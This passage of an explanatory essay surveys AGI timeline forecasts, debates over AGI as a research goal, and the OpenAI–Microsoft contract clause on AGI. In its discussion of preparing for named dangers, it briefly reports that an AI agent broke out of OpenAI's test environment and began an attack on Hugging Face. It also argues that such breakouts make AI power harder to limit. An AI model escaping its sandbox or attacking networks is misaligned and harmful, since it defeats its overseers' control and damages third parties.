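The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a narrower event, which it calls the "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Defining the event by a company's choice avoids arguments about intelligence, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company would choose if it never faces that choice.

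Kokotajlo's median for this event moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that his colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians slightly earlier again.

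The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in 2025 about AI taking over AI research. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), Lifland explained that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the end of 2025 that median had moved later than 2027, and in 2026 it moved earlier again. *AI 2027* presented one detailed path as plausible but did not forecast that events would follow it.

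The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing an Automated Coder would need, which tied the forecast to a measured trend that others can check. But METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest systems reliably, so its measurements are less useful to the model than before. The definition of an Automated Coder covers only software, which AI companies can test cheaply and have strong reasons to automate first. An Automated Coder in 2028 would support an early date for AGI mainly if automated coding greatly speeds up the rest of AI research.

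### What laboratory leaders say

The leaders of AI companies mostly give earlier dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their predictions of human-level AI as between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 2026 or 2027, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026). By contrast, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the FRI panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

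Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used to be among the more cautious AI leaders. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) traces how his estimate changed. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away (2030 to 2035). By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, possibly sooner. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that it was two to three years away (2028 or 2029) and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". That range includes 2029, the year Kurzweil has predicted since 1999.

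Hassabis also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a respectable reason, but it makes his statements harder to read as plain forecasts. Company leaders also have to attract investors, customers and researchers, and raising money is easier if they promise AGI in 2028 rather than 2050.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts this with a forecast from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because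 Clark's event could happen without such a tripling, for instance if the AI were capable but chips were scarce.

People inside AI companies see unreleased models and know how quickly their own work is changing. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic employees and American adults. Among the employees, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the employees, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

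The employees may be better informed. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and many employees own shares in their company. Their jobs also involve a lot of programming, which AI does unusually well, so both groups could be right about their own work. For example, a programmer could be right to expect AI to do most of his job by 2030, even if a nurse is right to expect it to do little of hers.

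### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters outside the AI companies have often underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a four-month tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, which Rose Hadshar describes as rewarding both accurate predictions and persuasive reasons. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and its experts 8.6 per cent (FRI, 2025).

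AI researchers made a similar error if OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds up. In 2023, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Navier–Stokes is one of these, and OpenAI announced its proposed solution three years later.

The 2026 panel was slightly too cautious even over a few weeks. The median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability, and the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so AI had covered most of the expected gain with more than seven months left.

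Prominent individuals have made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026 and found one correct, the mathematics gold medal. It counted four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
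- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The Ledger covers the most prominent predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such people are right. It is more informative that the forecasts that proved too slow were about tests with clear answers, while those that proved too fast were mostly about jobs. Radiologists, for example, still have work because they do more than read scans and because hospitals change slowly.

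The FRI's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation, so a forecast of AGI resembles the forecasts about jobs more than the one about the olympiad. The forecasts about tests predicted dates that were too late, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late as well, but it doesn't justify moving that date earlier by the same amount.

### Where 2029 and 2045 fall

In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The table shows the chances for Kurzweil's two years, estimated from four sets of forecasts by assuming that the chance rises in a straight line between the published points.

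| Forecast | Event | Chance by 2029 | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task | 14% | 46% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Well under 20% | 31% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The harder of its two questions | 32% | 75% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 32% | 75% |

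Most forecasters expect human-level AI after 2029, but few would call that date absurd. If "human-level" means only meeting the criteria of the easier Metaculus question, 2029 is slightly later than that question's median forecast.

The last column isn't direct evidence about Kurzweil's singularity, because all four events are versions of human-level AI. But the 2023 survey also asked what would follow HLMI, and the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. By these estimates, explosive progress by 2045 would be unlikely if HLMI arrived in 2043, whereas arrival in 2029 would leave sixteen years for progress to speed up. Kurzweil's 2045 date is therefore much more plausible if his 2029 date for human-level AI is roughly right. Even then, explosive progress wouldn't have to involve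 people merging with machines, which none of these forecasts covered.

Slow adoption could cause further delay. Alexander gives only an even chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them. Counting from his median date for AGI, those ten years would end in about 2044.

### Whether researchers expect scaling to succeed

All these dates depend partly on whether today's methods can reach AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about this in a survey for its March 2025 report (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and 475 people answered the survey, 67 per cent of them from universities and 53 per cent from North America.

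Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticising the vast investments in scaling.

The question wasn't about when AGI will arrive, so this result doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far away, though readers often take it that way. The question also didn't define what counts as a current approach. Since early 2025, companies have trained models to reason at length and given them tools and better ways to keep notes. Someone who regards these as new methods can accept the survey's result and still expect AGI soon.

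A small survey from October 2026 shows that some researchers think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough but is already here or will arrive within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and another 19 per cent within three to five. 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so at least 18 per cent of respondents must hold both views.

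The AAAI survey also asked what researchers should aim for. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and only 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly. The 77 per cent don't necessarily oppose AGI, because a researcher could want to build it and still put safety first.

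## Arguments for and against making AGI a research goal

Most respondents to the AAAI survey ranked an acceptable balance of risks and benefits above the direct pursuit of AGI, but this does not settle whether AGI is a good goal. Supporters argue that it keeps researchers working on the hardest and most valuable problems. Critics argue that AGI is too vague to aim at and that pursuing it draws money and talent away from testable goals.

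Both sides often conflate two goals. AGI can be a direction, in which case researchers prefer methods that work on more kinds of problem and set no completion date. It can also be a deliverable that a laboratory promises to build within, say, ten years. A direction only requires people to judge which of two projects leads further towards generality, while a deliverable also requires a criterion for completion, a budget and some reason to believe the budget is big enough.

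### Whether generality needs its own research

Goertzel's case for AGI research starts from what he calls the core AGI hypothesis:

1. AI systems with broad abilities that carry over to very unfamiliar situations differ in kind from narrow systems.
2. Research on narrow systems therefore teaches people little about building general ones.
3. So anyone who wants general systems should study them directly.

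John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave a reason to believe the first step. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy distinguished bounded situations, in which a designer can list in advance everything that might matter, from common-sense situations, in which no such list can be complete. A chess program only has to deal with the board and the rules. Someone trying to catch a flight may have to deal with a strike, a lost passport, a sick child or some other problem that a programmer didn't list. McCarthy (1983) had complained in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that programs with expert knowledge were often very impressive in their own fields but "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind.

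The history of chess programs also supports Goertzel. Open Philanthropy (2016), an American foundation, quotes an account of the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that if they understood how people play great chess, they would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue later played great chess, but it brought its makers no closer to a machine that could do anything else.

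Language models cast some doubt on the second step. Their developers trained them on one simple-looking task, predicting the next word, and the models learned some law, programming and arithmetic. Goertzel's supporters can reply that predicting all of human writing is not a narrow task. That may be true, but few people would have called the task general before they saw the results, so the hypothesis is little help in choosing between projects in advance.

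The first step is uncertain too. Astra did far better on unfamiliar games once it could keep its earlier reasoning. If engineers can add missing abilities piece by piece like this, general and narrow systems may differ only in degree. A 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described a future in which many separate AI services together reach superintelligence before anyone builds a general agent. Goertzel's hypothesis gives some researchers a good reason to study unfamiliar situations directly, but it doesn't show that the whole field should organise itself around them.

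### The drift towards tools

Nilsson and McCarthy worried that without an explicit long-term goal, AI researchers would end up making special-purpose tools. Such tools bring results and customers within a few years, while work on general intelligence may bring neither for decades, and researchers respond to those rewards. If tools alone never lead to general intelligence, the field will never reach it.

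Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described how AI had moved from general problem solvers to "performance programs" for particular kinds of expertise. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained that pressure toward such programs had led many researchers to redefine AI so that people kept the parts of a task that a human-level program would have to do itself. A route planner, for example, finds the quickest way to a meeting but leaves its user to decide whether the meeting is worth the trip. McCarthy thought this harmed students most.

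There is good evidence that the drift happened. Nilsson's (2010) history of AI listed dozens of specialised tools, including ATHENA, which advised doctors at American veterans' hospitals on high blood pressure. Its technology descended from MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, so after three decades MYCIN's successors still gave medical advice. Many of these tools were useful. When two cardiologists checked one device's heart-rhythm readings for 3,954 patients, they had to correct only 7.8 per cent.

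Long-term research can also produce tools with uses the researchers weren't aiming for. Route planners and computer games commonly find paths with a search method called A* or a close variant. Nilsson and two colleagues published A* in 1968 while working on Shakey, a robot meant to perceive its surroundings and reason about its own actions.

Nilsson didn't want researchers to abandon specialised programs. He predicted in 1995 that general programs would use them as tools, much as people do, and this now looks like a good forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. Language models were mediocre at chess, but a more capable version of OpenAI's o3 model could play at a superhuman level by downloading and running a chess engine.

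However, the argument about drift is much weaker now than when Nilsson and McCarthy made it. The richest AI companies now spend most of their money on general models, so AGI research no longer needs protection from the popularity of narrow tools. By the same reasoning, the field should now protect whatever work the pursuit of AGI crowds out.

### Whether general methods have won

A third argument for AGI is that simpler methods that learn or search with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken programs with built-in expert knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so this pattern should continue, and researchers should therefore aim for generality. The AI researcher Richard Sutton called the pattern "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay.

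The conclusion rests on confusing general methods with general systems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) but still recommend specialised systems. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts protein shapes, but they think such a program will always benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for this task, learned largely from data and made dramatic gains with training and a design specific to it.

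Progress since 2020 doesn't clearly support either side. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, a specific engineering goal. OpenAI, whose stated mission was AGI, then trained ever larger transformers to predict text of every kind. Much of the willingness to bet on the design came from people who wanted a general system.

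Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad show the same mixture. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later it reached the gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. The second result only partly supports the case for generality, because Google had given that version extra training on mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions. General training probably accounts for most of the breadth of current models, but many of their largest gains in skill have come from pursuing specific goals such as mathematics and programming.

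The success of learned systems also has a drawback for anyone who wants AGI for the sake of science. McCarthy hoped to build intelligence from logic so that its builders would understand how it worked. In slides from 2004, he allowed that a learning system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding", which is roughly what has happened so far.

### Preparing for what people have named

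The safety argument is that governments and companies prepare only for dangers they have named. A machine as capable as people in every field could be dangerous in ways that no narrow system is, and preparations take years. On this view, researchers should therefore say openly that they may be building AGI.

These premises support naming AGI as a possibility, but they don't by themselves support making it a goal. People can prepare for something without trying to bring it about, as engineers do for earthquakes. To justify the goal, supporters must also argue that somebody will build AGI anyway and that it would be better for careful people to build it first. But if every laboratory reasons this way, they may all go faster than any of them thinks safe.

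"AGI" is also probably the wrong name for the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the capacity to solve a given task, from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that people can keep even a very capable system as a tool, because its power depends on what people let it do. They expect companies to have strong business reasons for proper oversight, and regulators can reinforce those reasons.

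The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, because it began when an agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the environment was badly designed, and they say people control design. But breaking out is also a capability, and as systems get better at it, people will find it harder to limit a system's power without limiting its abilities.

The attack also happened without any agreement that AGI had arrived. A more specific warning sign, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, would have been more useful beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the world needs early warning of AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, but point out that definitions of AGI don't provide it. Anthropic's threshold for doubled research progress is closer to meeting that need, because it is based on the change that would matter.

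### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the most detailed case against AGI as a goal in their 2025 paper. They reason that a field chooses good goals only if people can state them clearly, test them and justify them to others. They describe six traps that hinder this and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

1. The illusion of consensus is the belief that people who share a word also share a goal. Huang's billion-dollar app and the valuable work in OpenAI's charter are very different standards for AGI, but someone who saw only the headlines would think that Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing the same machine.
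2. Supercharging bad science means that a vague goal allows vague experiments. One group of researchers took a model's ability to connect objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", a word that usually refers to something people do. If nobody states in advance what would count as failure, almost any result can look like progress towards AGI.
3. Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. Some psychologists prefer a purely statistical definition of human intelligence because cultures disagree about what intelligence is. But somebody still has to choose which tests go into the statistics.
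4. A goal lottery occurs when luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. They chase the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings money and reputation, even if the score is a poor guide to how a system performs in real use.
5. Generality debt builds up when people rely on a flexible tool to postpone decisions, much as a software team postpones repairs. A hospital might buy a general assistant and discover only later that nobody had decided how often it may be wrong about a drug dose.
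6. Normalised exclusion means leaving out people whom the technology will affect. In 2015 image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and companies had still not properly solved the problem more than eight years later. The cost of computing also shuts out universities, so a few companies set the goals.

These are real problems, but several of the examples have nothing to do with AGI. The image-recognition software was narrow, and researchers pursued high benchmark scores long before they hoped for general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI makes the traps worse, but they don't measure this effect. Doing so would require comparing research that pursues AGI with research that doesn't. The effect is still plausible, because companies can raise far more money by promising AGI than by promising a better tumour detector, and money strengthens most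 of the incentives the paper describes.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that a better definition of AGI would not be enough to make it a good research goal, though they admit that they can't rule this out. They also acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoid at least the first trap by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. But they argue that people mostly want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word has acquired a cultural meaning that a careful definition can't remove.

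They recommend that the field set specific goals, pursue several at once, and give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them. This could mean sharing computing power more evenly among different approaches. They point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong, so backing only one approach risks missing the best one.

That history supports having many research goals, including AGI. Human-level AI was unfashionable in the years Nilsson and McCarthy complained about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to making AGI the guiding goal of the whole field, but someone who accepts their objection could still want a few laboratories to pursue AGI.

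If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI. They reply that people already have good ways of testing whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers. Those tests work for a particular product, but they can't show whether a cure for a rare disease benefits humanity more than cheaper electricity does.

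### Whether a goal can be vague

Medicine's goal of better health is also vague, but it has guided research very well. Doctors disagree about whether mild sadness or ordinary ageing is a failure of health, and the answer depends partly on values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested ideas can be useful, citing work on privacy which found that disagreement about the idea helps people adapt it to new technology.

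Medical researchers can work toward a goal as vague as health because they usually test specific outcomes, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure or whether patients live longer, and a trial can show that the drug has failed. They also need only to make people healthier, so they can make progress without agreeing on when a person is perfectly healthy or setting a date for achieving health.

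Researchers can treat generality as a matter of degree. People who disagree about whether GPT-5 was AGI can agree that it was more general than GPT-4. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged tests of intelligence by whether they help researchers make progress. A set of smaller tests, such as learning a new game or remembering a correction, can show a team whether its system is improving, while a single distant pass-or-fail test is little help if the system will fail it both this year and next.

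The vagueness of the term "AGI" becomes a serious problem when people treat AGI as something they will finish. A laboratory that has promised AGI by a certain date can choose the definition afterwards, and it will have good financial reasons to choose one that is easy to meet.

### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject AGI as a milestone even if everyone agreed on a definition. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project's atomic bombs, which exploded unmistakably and had an immediate effect on the war. With AGI, they argue, no level of ability stands out as the important one, and the effects would arrive slowly because businesses have to find uses for the technology, train staff and reorganise work. Electricity and computers took decades to spread in this way. Even during the Industrial Revolution, average economic growth stayed below 3 per cent a year.

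Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem with each basis they consider for a definition of AGI. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic effects depends on the world as much as on the system. However able an AI system is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society rightly refuses to let it run large experiments on people. A definition based on internal reasoning is hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe whether a system reasons as people do. Test scores are easy to observe, but defining AGI by them encourages companies to build systems that do well on tests and badly at work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in hindsight, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

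The record of earlier forecasts supports the view that AI will affect jobs slowly. Radiologists, for instance, kept their jobs long after Hinton expected them to be obsolete. But some effects can be fast even if most businesses adopt AI slowly. AI companies use their own products and can adopt a new model within days. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, a large change that didn't require hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. Harm can be just as quick, because a single group of AI agents can attack a network even if no other business uses them.

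Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for part of this in their AI Snake Oil essay, writing that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might have some sudden effects even if adoption stayed slow. Their claim that AGI is not a useful threshold still holds, because neither the faster research nor the attack depended on a system crossing such a threshold. But their broader expectation of slow change seems less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

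Narayanan and Kapoor also mention an essay in which the writer Jasmine Sun concludes that AGI is better as an aspiration for the AI community than as a technical milestone. They call her essay similar in substance to theirs, so their argument still allows researchers to aim for more general systems.

### Specialists that learn fast

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, propose replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. The researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, much as Chollet does, but they reject both human performance as the standard and the word "general".

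Goldfeder and colleagues reason that people are specialists who can't see their own limits. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet programmers can easily write a program that beats him. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, with Elon Musk's agreement, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

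Goldfeder and colleagues are right that humans cannot solve all possible problems, but most people who define AGI by human abilities never claimed that humans could. The criticism applies more to the word "general" than to the goal. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the word matters, because people who believe humans are general will waste effort on imitating them.

Their mathematical argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method is best for every problem. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and must predict the third. A program that repeats the second digit is right for four of the eight possible strings, and so is one that always picks the opposite. If all eight are equally likely, neither program is better.

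The theorem depends on that last condition. If 000 and 111 turn up more often than the other strings, the program that repeats the digit does better. Real problems are full of such regularities, so one method can do well on a very wide range of them. The theorem doesn't rule out Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence either, because their formula gives simple environments more weight.

A more practical argument is that a system with limited resources must divide them among its tasks. How much this matters depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 10 units of training, but 9 of those units teach something that all the tasks share. Separate specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one system could learn all 100 tasks with 109. If the tasks had nothing in common, the general system would save nothing, and it might do worse if learning one task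 interfered with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but their slogan is about keeping the AI that folds proteins separate from the one that folds laundry, and those two tasks share very little.

The proposed goal is also less specialised than it sounds. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would meet many definitions of AGI soon after training. Measuring progress towards the goal would still require a list of tasks, because learning speed alone doesn't show which system is closer. For example, one system might learn each of ten new tasks in a day but fail to learn an eleventh, while another might take a week for each but learn all eleven. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify what makes a task useful, although they criticise other definitions for being hard to assess.

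Later evidence has weakened one of their objections to current language models. They cite LeCun's argument that errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n words are right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives about 37 per cent for 100 words and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 words. Yet METR found that a model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which involves writing far more than 1,000 words. The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the whole answer, but current models can often notice and correct their mistakes.

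Their call for more variety in research doesn't depend on this argument, because researchers could follow it whether or not they called the result AGI. They want more work on systems that learn how the world behaves and use that knowledge to plan, and on combinations of specialised parts.

### A direction or a ten-year deliverable

The arguments look quite different once the two goals are separate:

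| Argument | AGI as a direction | AGI as a ten-year deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| General systems differ in kind | Supports some direct research on generality | Gives no reason to expect success within ten years |
| Fields drift towards tools | Supports keeping a long-term goal | Little support, because a deadline also rewards quick results |
| General methods have won | Supports general methods more than general systems | Weak support, since past success doesn't show how much work remains |
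| People prepare for what they name | Supports preparation more than pursuit | Counts against a rushed deadline |
| Six traps | Weak if AGI is one goal among several | Strong, because money and reputation depend on an unclear finishing line |
| AGI is not a milestone | Hardly applies | Strong, because nobody can tell when the work is complete |
| Fast-learning specialists are better | Changes which research counts as progress | Applies equally, and sets no date of its own |

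Researchers have set a ten-year deadline for human-level AI before, and missing it didn't make the long-term goal unreasonable. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which seemed plausible then. He missed the deadline by a very wide margin but spent another forty years arguing for human-level AI as a long-term goal.

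Today's laboratories have far better evidence of progress than McCarthy had in 1963, but they still have no agreed test for when they have reached AGI. A laboratory that wants a ten-year goal could promise something narrower, such as a system that learns an unfamiliar office job in a month as well as a new employee does, and still remembers its manager's corrections a year later. Outsiders could check whether the laboratory had succeeded, and even an AGI sceptic would have to admit that such a system was more general than those of 2026.

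## What happened when AGI became a contract term and a company goal

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft attached financial consequences to the arrival of AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. That access was limited, as OpenAI announced that July that it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

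The limit had a public purpose, since whoever held the rights to a machine that could do most people's jobs might become extremely powerful. OpenAI's founders had set the organization up as a non-profit to spread the benefits. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes the clause as a safeguard against commercial exploitation or abuse.

### Who could declare AGI

The 2019 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's position was that its six-member non-profit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover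 such a system.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. The Information, a technology news site, wrote in December 2024 that a system would count as AGI only if it could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The site cited documents OpenAI had given to investors. The companies had not published the agreement, so the figure depends on that report.

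The profit threshold apparently concerned the ability to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them to check whether it had been met. It also didn't measure intelligence, since a narrow system that placed advertisements very well might earn $100 billion, while a general system that OpenAI gave away to hospitals would earn nothing. The condition did protect Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

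The clause affected the two companies long before anyone could claim to have built AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* notes that the board's power to declare AGI gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract, or at least leverage in negotiations. Suppose Microsoft's access was worth $100 billion and its lawyers saw a 10 per cent chance of an early declaration surviving in court. Removing the clause would then have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft, even if both companies privately thought AGI was decades away. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* describes the later negotiations as acrimonious, with Microsoft fighting hard to keep its access.

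### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI.

This last change removed most of the clause's original purpose, because Microsoft could now sell products built on AGI and the clause no longer prevented commercial use. It mainly determined how long Microsoft would receive payments, exclusive rights and access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, in OpenAI's new for-profit company. Fortune (2025) called these significant concessions and noted that the negotiations had been the main obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring.

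A panel is a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, since OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but it helps less with the definition. The companies had not announced who would sit on the panel or which criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Without a shared rule, they would end up arguing about whom to appoint instead of what AGI means. A panel that included Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, might have approved a declaration immediately, while one chosen by Marcus might have refused for years.

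Neither chief executive seemed to have much faith in the term. Altman had dismissed its usefulness that August, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had been scornful in February about companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone, as The Decoder noted. Their companies still kept it in their contract. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

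### The end of the clause

Two months later, on 27 April, they replaced the terms that depended on AGI. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
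| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No terms announced |
| Other cloud providers | Could not offer most access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface until AGI | Can offer all OpenAI products |

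Neither company stated outright that the AGI clause had ended. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, which is hard to read any other way. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI were also dropped. So when Brockman talked about an "AGI era" that September, his words did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have put years of payments at stake.

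The companies tried a definition based on work, reportedly added a profit threshold, then added a panel, and finally settled on dates. A court can easily verify that a date has passed, but the dates apply regardless of progress in AI. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that can do almost anyone's job, Microsoft's licence will continue exactly as it would have if progress had stopped in 2026.

The companies had reasons to renegotiate besides the difficulty of defining AGI, so that difficulty alone doesn't explain why the clause failed. The Information reported that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft also gained from the new terms, because it no longer had to pay out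 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In March it warned prospective investors that its dependence on Microsoft was a risk (The Standard, *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*). In June it confidentially filed the first paperwork for a stock market listing, though *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that it had not decided on a date. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap on payments to Microsoft at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. Because investors like to know what a company owes, a cap would have helped to sell shares even if everyone had agreed on what AGI was.

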